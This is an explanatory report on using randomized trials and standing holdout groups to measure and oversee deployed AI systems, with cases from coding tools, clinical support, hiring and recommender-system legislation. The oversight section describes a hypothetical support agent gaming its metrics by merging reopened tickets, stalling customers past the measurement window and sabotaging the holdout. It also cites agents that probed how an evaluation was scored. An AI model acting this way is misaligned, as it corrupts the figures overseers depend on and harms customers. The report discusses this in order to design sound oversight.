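The comparison assumes that early and late adopters would otherwise have changed in similar ways, which is plausible but less certain than if adoption had been assigned at random. A company would still be wrong to judge its agents by lines of code.

In June 2026 an American export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days, which created a comparison that developers could not opt out of. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used the model. Most switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. When these developers had access to Fable 5, the share of their changes merged (accepted into the project) within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher than when they did not, relative to developers who never used it (interval −1.4 to +4.3).

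The share of changes merged is too weak a measure to support Hua's conclusion that better benchmark scores did not lead to more finished work. Developers were getting 92.7% of their changes merged before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 changes, the developers who wrote them had merged 95% themselves. A merge therefore mostly shows that a developer decided to keep their own code, and would not show whether a model had helped them write better code or attempt harder work.

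### Field trials that followed the outcome

Some trials of deployed systems have measured both a quick result and a later one. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an assistant for clinicians in Kenya. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports a trial of an AI voice agent that interviews job applicants. The table compares the two trials.

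| System | Who ran the trial | What the lottery assigned | Quick measure | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical assistant | Kenyan and British researchers with Penda Health, funded by the Gates Foundation | 103 clinicians, who saw the 9,347 patients analysed | Better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans | No significant change in treatment failure within 14 days |
| AI interviewer | Two researchers with a recruitment firm | About 67,000 job applications | 12% more job offers | 18% more people started work and stayed at least a month |

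The quick measure improved in both trials and in the two Taobao trials of tools for support workers. Of these four, only the interview trial found a clear improvement later.

### A clinical assistant in Kenya

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma see patients. Its assistant, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read what an officer typed into a patient's record and show a green, yellow or red signal with advice. A trial ran in 16 clinics from April to July 2025. It randomly assigned officers, rather than patients, to the groups with and without the advice, because an officer who saw the advice for one patient might apply it to the next.

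When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, officers with the assistant had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for their notes, for their diagnoses and for their treatment plans. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the assistant group and 2.0% in the other group. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering from a missed diagnosis.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate reversed direction, with the odds of failure 23% lower in the assistant group (interval 45% lower to 8% higher). The lottery had spread officers with and without the assistant unevenly across clinics, so a clinic with sicker patients could easily distort the raw comparison. At one clinic, 585 patients saw officers without the assistant and 90 saw officers with it, while at another the numbers were 24 and 329.

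The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but not a modest benefit. Its best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Five fewer would mean preventing about a quarter of all failures, and the model cost only four cents per patient, so the result doesn't justify dismissing the assistant. But it does show that a benefit to patients is much harder to demonstrate than better paperwork. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalisation would take more than 100,000 patients.

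Several things could explain why better notes did not clearly lead to better health. Officers could copy the assistant's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement in the notes may reflect the model's writing more than the officers' decisions. Officers also often ignored its warnings. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, experts rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate or mostly so, but officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. Finally, many patients with minor infections recover whatever the clinician does.

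An earlier study at Penda had looked more favourable. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, from Penda and OpenAI, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without a nearly identical tool. According to Agweyu and colleagues, the study found better records and fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment with the tool. If Penda had stopped there, it would have had good evidence that the tool improved its clinicians' work and could easily have assumed that patients were healthier too. Even after the later trial, the University of Birmingham's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, put the quick measure, clinicians' decisions, in its headline and the patients' results in the line below.

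### Job interviews by a voice agent

The recruitment trial randomly assigned each applicant to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview and decided whom to hire. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned to an AI or human interviewer without a choice, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment.

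Later outcomes make it less likely that the AI increased offers by making weak applicants sound good. Starts and one-month retention rose by the same proportion, so the people hired after an AI interview seem to have been about as likely to stay, and Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in their productivity. They think the AI did well because its interviews were more consistent and drew out more of the information that recruiters needed. *Voice AI in Firms*, an earlier version of the paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), notes that professional recruiters had forecast a different result.

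This is a stronger result for an operator's actual goal than those from Penda and Taobao. However, a month is a short time in a job, and the trial covered one firm and one type of work. The result may also overstate the effect of using AI for every interview. If the employers had a fixed number of vacancies, some of the extra offers made to applicants in the AI group would otherwise have gone to applicants in the human group.

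### Which lotteries still work

Trials that assign individual tasks to be done with or without AI are the first to fail as people come to rely on it. Workers know how much harder each task will be without AI and can keep the ones that would suffer most out of the trial. Assigning each worker to have AI or not for all their tasks removes that choice. This worked at Penda, where officers without the assistant carried on as usual. It works much less well once people have built their routines around a tool, because they may refuse to join the trial.

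Paying participants more to work without AI only partly solves this problem. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. But offering everyone a 29% bonus to go without AI would mostly attract the half who value it least, so the trial would still miss those who gain most from it. METR suggests asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI, then taking it away from some of them at random.

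Even a trial that everyone joins may overstate the benefit of AI, because people who are out of practice may be slower without it than they were before they had it. One developer in METR's second study compared working by hand to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. A trial that takes AI away measures how much people slow down without it, which can be more than AI originally sped them up.

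Assigning the people served to groups avoids most of these problems. Customers and job applicants don't have to do the work, so they have little reason to withhold the hard cases. Some applicants did refuse the AI interviewer, but few people are likely to refuse a human one. The invented company can therefore keep running its customer holdout after its staff come to depend on AI for other work, as long as some can still solve problems without the agent. If those staff lose their skills, the holdout's 71% will fall, and the agent will appear to improve even if its performance hasn't changed.

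Two other comparisons are still possible. A company can assign people to different versions of a system, as METR did in its pilot, to find out whether an upgrade is worthwhile. To learn the value of having AI at all, it should randomize access when it first introduces a tool, before anyone depends on it. For example, it could give the tool to randomly chosen teams first and to the others a few months later.

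### How fast the results age

An estimate of how much time an AI coding tool saves can be out of date within a year. METR's first study ended in June 2025, and by February 2026 METR believed that developers were gaining more from AI than its figures had shown. The participant who wrote about withholding tasks noticed the models improve within a few months of taking part.

Clinical trials take even longer. Penda enrolled its last patient in July 2025. The paper came out on 26 June 2026, according to the medical reference service Epocrates. OpenAI had planned to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT four months before that. Agweyu and colleagues therefore describe their result as a "temporal benchmark" rather than a lasting estimate of what such tools can do.

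Findings about how people and organisations respond to AI may stay true for longer than the percentages these trials measured. A better model won't necessarily make clinicians act on its warnings or give a firm more people to review code. Even these findings may not hold if, for instance, companies let AI approve code without a human reviewer.

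## Can holdouts serve as standing oversight of AI agents?

The trials described so far ended after weeks or months. An operator could instead keep a holdout for as long as its agent is in service, and correct or withdraw the agent if the results turn bad. Three claims support using holdouts as oversight. The comparison covers real use, not only the situations a developer thought to test. It doesn't require understanding how the model works. And it relies on outcomes, such as whether a customer's washing machine still runs a month later, rather than on the system's own reports.

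These claims hold fairly well for a system that only ranks posts, but less well for agents that plan, use tools and share files and software with other agents.

### Real use

A live comparison includes customer problems that nobody thought to put in the tests before release. It also works for an agent that behaves better when it recognises a test, because the test consists of ordinary tickets. If the agent treats every ticket well in case someone is checking, the company still gets the behaviour it wants.

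A holdout result covers only the situations the agent faced, and what it was able to do, during the measurement period. Suppose the hypothetical agent makes up order details whenever the order database is offline. If the database stays up all spring, the spring results won't show the fault. Results from a period when the agent could refund up to $100 are also poor evidence of how it will behave with a limit of $1,000. The company should treat an agent with a new tool or permission as a new system and test it with an even split.

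### No insight into the model

The company needs only two averages to calculate the agent's effect of −1 point. The calculation would be the same if nobody understood the model, or if the model gave false explanations of its behaviour. This is an advantage over oversight that depends on reading an agent's reasoning.

However, the whole −1 point effect could come from customers who write poor English, if they make up 4% of customers and the agent lowers the share of their problems that get solved by 25 points. The company could find this with an uplift analysis only if it had recorded how well customers write.

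The company also needs to understand the agent's surroundings, even if it can ignore the model's internals. Agents often save notes in a customer's record or a shared folder for later use. If the old and new versions share these notes, the comparison between them will be less reliable. Giving each version its own copy of the workspace prevents this, but the company first has to find everything the two versions share.

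### Outcomes the agent doesn't report

Unlike a ranking algorithm, which can't edit the answers to a survey, an agent with tools can often write to the ticket system, the order database and the customer's record, where the company gets its figures.

Suppose the invented agent tidies up by merging each reopened ticket into a new one, so that the old ticket never counts as reopened. If it does this for three customers in 100, the measured share of solved problems rises from 70% to 73%, and the measured effect goes from −1 point to +2. The agent could produce the same result by telling those customers that a spare part will take five weeks, because they would wait until day 35 to complain and the company counts their problems as solved on day 30.

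Because the result is a difference, an agent can also improve its score by making the holdout's results worse. If the agent passes many difficult tickets to staff without any notes, the staff will have less time for the holdout's customers. If they then solve 68% of the holdout's problems instead of 71%, an agent that still solves 70% will appear two points better than the staff instead of one point worse.

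Some agents may plan against the measurement, though none of this requires them to. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had tried to learn how it was scored. A support agent could learn about the 30-day rule from an internal document, or see a satisfaction survey in a customer's file.

The company can accidentally create the same problem by training the agent on holdout results, much as OpenAI trained ChatGPT on thumbs ratings, or by keeping whichever versions score best. To use a holdout for oversight, the company should therefore keep at least some outcome measures out of both training and the choice of versions.

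### The arithmetic of rare harm

Many of the harms that people fear from agents are rare, and a holdout is a poor instrument for detecting rare events. With 5% of customers held out, the number needed to detect a rise in the rate of harm from p₀ to p₁ is roughly

customers = 2.8² × (p₀/0.05 + p₁/0.95) / (p₁ − p₀)².

The 2.8 again gives an 80% chance of detection. Here is the result for an agent that doubles the rate of harm at a company with 10,000 new customers a week.

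| Rate of harm without the agent (invented) | Customers needed | Time needed | Cases of harm in the holdout | Extra cases the agent causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17,000 | Under 2 weeks | 9 | 165 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.7 million | Over 3 years | 9 | 165 |
| 1 in 1 million | 170 million | Over 330 years | 9 | 165 |

The last two columns don't change because the test depends on how many people are harmed, regardless of how long that takes. With only about nine cases in the holdout, the formula's normal approximation is rough, and an exact test would need about 50% more customers.

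A larger holdout reduces the damage as well as the delay. With an even split, detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 470,000 customers, or 47 weeks, and the agent causes about 24 extra cases in that time instead of 165. This is another reason to start a new agent with an even split.

The company can often get an answer sooner by measuring something more common that leads to the harm. Suppose 1 in 100 pieces of unsafe repair advice ends in an injury. An injury rate of 1 in 10,000 then corresponds to unsafe advice in 1 case in 100. Engineers could detect a doubling of unsafe advice by reviewing about 2,300 cases from each group, and a 5% holdout supplies that many in under five weeks. This assumes that unsafe advice from the agent injures people as often as unsafe advice from staff, which could be wrong if customers trust one more than the other.

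For some harms, the company needs no comparison group. If the agent emails one customer's address to another, an engineer can trace the mistake in the logs, and a single case is enough to act on. A holdout is most useful for harms that also happen without the agent, such as unsolved problems and wrongly refused refunds, because nobody can tell from one refused refund whether the staff would have paid it.

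### Delay, updates and harm that nobody can undo

The goal takes 30 days to measure, so the company is always judging the agent as it was a month earlier. If it releases a new version every two weeks, it will have released two more before it knows how well the first one solved problems.

Each version also serves too few customers for a precise result. In two weeks the company sees 20,000 customers and holds out 1,000 of them, which gives a minimum detectable effect of 4.2 points. Over a quarter the minimum falls to 1.6 points, but the result is then an average over about six versions. If five of them match the staff and the sixth has a solve rate six points lower, the quarterly effect is −1 point, which is below the minimum, so the bad version is easy to miss. Old logs can't make up for the small sample when a new version acts very differently from the last.

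The company could release less often. If it gives a new version to half its customers for two weeks and then waits for the 30-day results, it can make one well-tested release about every six weeks. Many software teams would find that slow, but the company needs that long to learn whether a release helped before building on it.

Even a quick result comes too late for some harms. The company can reopen a ticket or pay a refund it wrongly refused, but it can't reverse a house fire. Rolling back the agent protects only future customers. A company that would not accept even one such case has to prevent it before release by testing the agent and limiting what it can do.

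### People outside the comparison

A customer holdout measures effects on customers, but agents also affect people who are in neither group. Suppose the invented agent settles disputes quickly by blaming the courier, and the courier company docks its drivers' pay. The holdout would show an improvement for customers but miss the drivers' lost pay. Measuring the drivers' pay wouldn't be enough, because the same drivers deliver to both groups. The company would have to assign whole regions to the agent or to staff, or investigate the drivers' complaints directly.

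Social media has a version of this problem. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, an article about a six-month experiment with alternative feeds, argues that the effects would be larger if a platform adopted the new rankings for everyone. Its reasons are that people who become less polarised also share less polarising material, and that journalists and politicians might change what they write to do well under the new ranking. A comparison between users misses this second effect.

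### A standing scheme for the support agent

The invented company could still make good use of a holdout with a limited purpose. When a customer first writes, the ticket system randomly assigns them to staff (5% of customers) or to the agent (the other 95%). Customers stay in their assigned group for 90 days and are counted in it even if they refuse to be held out. When a new version of the agent is ready, half of the agent's customers stay on the old one until the first 30-day results arrive.

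Someone outside the team that builds the agent, such as the company's internal auditor, should hold the list of assignments and the outcome data. The agent's account should have no access to either. The auditor takes outcomes from delivery and payment records where possible, and also phones 1,000 customers from each group every quarter. To stop the agent from treating these customers specially, the auditor picks them only after their tickets have closed, and calls on a random day between day 30 and day 60.

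These calls also test whether the records are accurate. If 1% of the staff's tickets and 3% of the agent's are marked as solved when the customer disagrees, 1,000 calls to each group's customers will usually reveal the difference. The company would then know that it can't trust its main figure, whatever caused the difference.

| What the company checks | When | What triggers action (invented thresholds) | Action |
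|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on problems solved | Every quarter and every year | The whole 95% interval is below −1 point | Return to the previous version |
| Unsafe repair advice, in 500 cases from each group | Every week | An always-valid interval shows an increase | Staff take over repair advice |
| Refunds wrongly refused, in sampled cases | Every month | An always-valid interval shows an increase | Staff approve every refusal |
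| The holdout's own share of solved problems | Every quarter | A change of more than 2 points | Look for interference |
| Any serious injury, fire or data leak | The same day | One case | Suspend the function and investigate |

The always-valid intervals account for the repeated checks. If each case takes five minutes to review, the weekly safety review will need about two full-time engineers.

Under the rule for problems solved, large losses are likely to trigger a rollback sooner than small ones. If the agent's solve rate is three percentage points below that of staff, a single quarterly review has about a 93% chance of triggering a rollback. For a two-point loss, the chance is 40% in a quarterly review and 93% in the annual review, which covers 26,000 held-out customers. If the true loss is exactly one point, which the company has decided to tolerate, each review has about a 2.5% chance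 of triggering a rollback.

This rule keeps the agent when the data are inconclusive. A stricter company could keep it only if the interval rules out a loss of three points or more. The choice between the rules matters most when the holdout is small. With a quarter's data, they lead to similar decisions. With only two weeks' data, the strict rule would have a nearly 50% chance of removing an agent that is exactly as good as the staff, while the lenient rule would keep most agents that are three points worse.

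A company can also roll back an agent only if something else can take over its work. If a fifth of the agent's customers end up with a human, the staff handle about 2,400 customers a week, including the holdout, and couldn't suddenly take all 10,000. The company should therefore keep the previous version ready to run and reserve the staff for the most dangerous kinds of request. Staff can take over those requests more easily if the holdout has kept some of them in practice.

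Other methods have to cover the problems that a holdout can't reveal quickly enough. Incident reports cover rare harms with a traceable cause, including harms to couriers and other outsiders. Case review covers faults that customers don't notice. Testing before release and limits on the agent's permissions cover harms that the company can't accept even once. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, ideally with independent researchers. Such an investigation can show why an agent did something, which a comparison of averages can't.

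### Proposals to make holdouts compulsory

The closest thing to a legal duty to keep a holdout is a proposal for recommender systems, which choose and order what people see online. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's March 2025 report *Better Feeds*, from a working group of researchers, technologists and policy specialists, calls on platforms to run holdout experiments continuously, each lasting at least 12 months. Platforms would publish the overall results, and independent auditors would check them.

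The Knight-Georgetown Institute then turned the idea into a template for American states, the *Better Feeds Model Bill*. The bill would require a platform to withhold changes to the design of its recommender system from at least one group of users for 12 months or more. This would apply to every design change, so the holdout would be cumulative. Each year the platform would publish its measures of "long-term user value", with the results for the holdout and for all other users.

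The bill defines long-term user value as outcomes that match people's considered, forward-looking preferences. A platform would have to base its measures of this value on what users tell it, such as through surveys or settings, or on predictions of their survey answers. Clicks, viewing time and likes would not count. By default, the recommender system would also have to maximise one or more of these measures.

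Bills introduced in two states follow the template closely. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026), also known as SB 3454, both repeat its definitions, annual disclosure and yearly audit at the company's expense.

| | Minnesota SF 4380 | Illinois SB 3454 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the detailed rules | Commissioner of commerce | Attorney General, by 1 January 2028 |
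| Main penalties | Users could claim $5,000 per violation, or their actual losses if higher | Those in the state's consumer fraud law |
| Introduced | 11 March 2026 | 5 February 2026 |
| Fate | Sent to committee, with no recorded vote | Sent to committee, with no recorded vote |

The Minnesota bill went to the Senate's commerce committee the day it was introduced. FastDemocracy's *SF 4380* (2026) lists no votes on it, and track.mn's *SF 4380* lists no version after the first. The Illinois bill went to a subcommittee on AI and social media in February. PRIA's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026) shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times, finally to 15 May, and that the bill gained a co-sponsor but did not receive a vote.

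Both states instead passed direct restrictions on children's feeds. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111* bans personalised feeds, infinite scrolling and several other features on the accounts of children aged 15 or under. NPR Illinois' *Illinois bill limits how social media companies can target feeds to children* (2026) reports that Illinois lawmakers voted unanimously to stop platforms from using minors' viewing history to choose what they see. Senator Sue Rezin, who had introduced the holdout bill, helped to write some of the language and said that lawmakers couldn't keep waiting for a perfect solution. A ban is easier to explain to voters than a holdout, which takes a year to produce a number. A ban also produces a visible change, but it won't by itself show either state whether children are better off.

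Alabama's House Bill 171 includes parts of the Knight-Georgetown Institute's programme, but not holdout experiments. The institute's *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions* (2026) praises the bill's rules on transparency and user control, and notes that lawmakers could still add the experiments.

### What the bills leave open

None of the three texts requires platforms to choose the holdout at random, and without random assignment the published comparison could be badly misleading. They leave how the groups are formed to later rules, and the Illinois act was to take effect a year before the deadline for those rules.

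The texts also set no minimum size for the holdout or the platform. They cover any website that does business in the state and uses personal data to choose which items to show, including products. The invented appliance company's shopping recommendations would apparently fall under the duty, although its support agent's replies probably would not. If the company had 3,000 customers in Minnesota and held out half of them for a year, its minimum detectable effect on a yes-or-no outcome would still be about five percentage points. A size threshold would be a sensible addition. Minnesota's existing disclosure law has one in Minnesota Statutes' *325M.32 Scope; Exclusions*, which limits the law to platforms with more than 10,000 monthly account holders in the state.

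One objection to standing holdouts is their cost. If a ticket costs the invented company $6 with staff and $1 with the agent, holding out 26,000 customers costs $130,000 a year. The reply is that a platform needs only one group for all its changes, and that the largest platforms have run such groups voluntarily for years. That reply is convincing for a company like Meta, but much less so for a small shop.

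Critics can also object that each company would choose its own measures. A company could ask a vague question about satisfaction, survey few people and truthfully report no difference. With 2,000 answers from the holdout, the minimum detectable effect is at least 0.06 standard deviations, which is larger than the typical effect of ranking changes on broad attitudes. The proposed audits would check that the results are accurate, but accurate results can still be uninformative. The ban on engagement measures helps, and publication would let outsiders criticise a poor choice of measure. Regulators could also prescribe a few common questions and require each platform to publish its minimum detectable effect.

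The bills also require only overall figures, although *Better Feeds*, in its wider recommendations, calls on platforms to measure harm to at-risk groups and publish the results.

A more serious worry is that a holdout could keep safety fixes from some users for a year. All three texts let the rule-writer exempt a change that reduces "direct and immediate" harm, provided it doesn't increase engagement or revenue. That condition stops a company from exempting a profitable change by calling it a safety measure, but it also excludes real safety fixes that are good for business. When YouTube ranked trashy videos lower, people eventually watched more, so a similar change that protected users could fail the test. Fixes for slow harms would not qualify either. It would be better to let platforms give any genuine safety fix to both groups at once, and have the auditor check that it is one. The holdout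 would still measure everything except those fixes.

### Disclosure and free speech

Minnesota already regulates social media platforms' experiments, but doesn't require platforms to run any. Under Minnesota Statutes' *325M.33 Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), platforms must describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users and publish certain results, such as whether people saw more content that they consider low quality. Thorburn and colleagues warn that such rules may discourage companies from studying their effects on society, for fear of having to publish bad news. If holdouts were compulsory, a company couldn't avoid the results by declining to run the test.

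It might also be harder to defend in court. NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies, sued over the disclosure law on 30 June 2025, the day before it took effect. NetChoice (2025) argues that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech and forces companies to reveal trade secrets. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, replies in the Minnesota Star Tribune's *'Speech-police regime'* (2025) that companies have tested addictive features on Minnesotans "effectively in secret". Thorburn and colleagues think that forcing an American platform to change its ranking for some users, even for a temporary experiment, could violate the First Amendment. A duty to keep an old ranking for some users would face a similar challenge.

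European law may be more open to experiments. Thorburn and colleagues noted in 2024 that auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act may run tests, including experiments, to check whether a platform complies. They thought researchers could probably obtain the results of past experiments but probably couldn't demand new ones.

### Monitoring rules for AI

*Article 72* of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. This category includes many systems used in hiring, education and credit scoring, but probably not a shop's support agent. Providers must follow a monitoring plan and, where relevant, analyse how their system interacts with other AI systems. That analysis is useful for agents that share an environment, but the article does not require a comparison group.

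The Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from a system's use to identify any need for immediate correction. This suits incidents and obvious faults much better than it suits a system that works as designed but achieves nothing.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, loosening its timetable and requirements. The Act had required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the Commission must now publish guidance instead, and the rules for high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring, will apply from December 2027 rather than August 2026. The guidance could still recommend comparison groups. Without them, the provider of a system that sorts job applications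 could collect every complaint and error report for years and never find out whether employers would have hired better people without the system.
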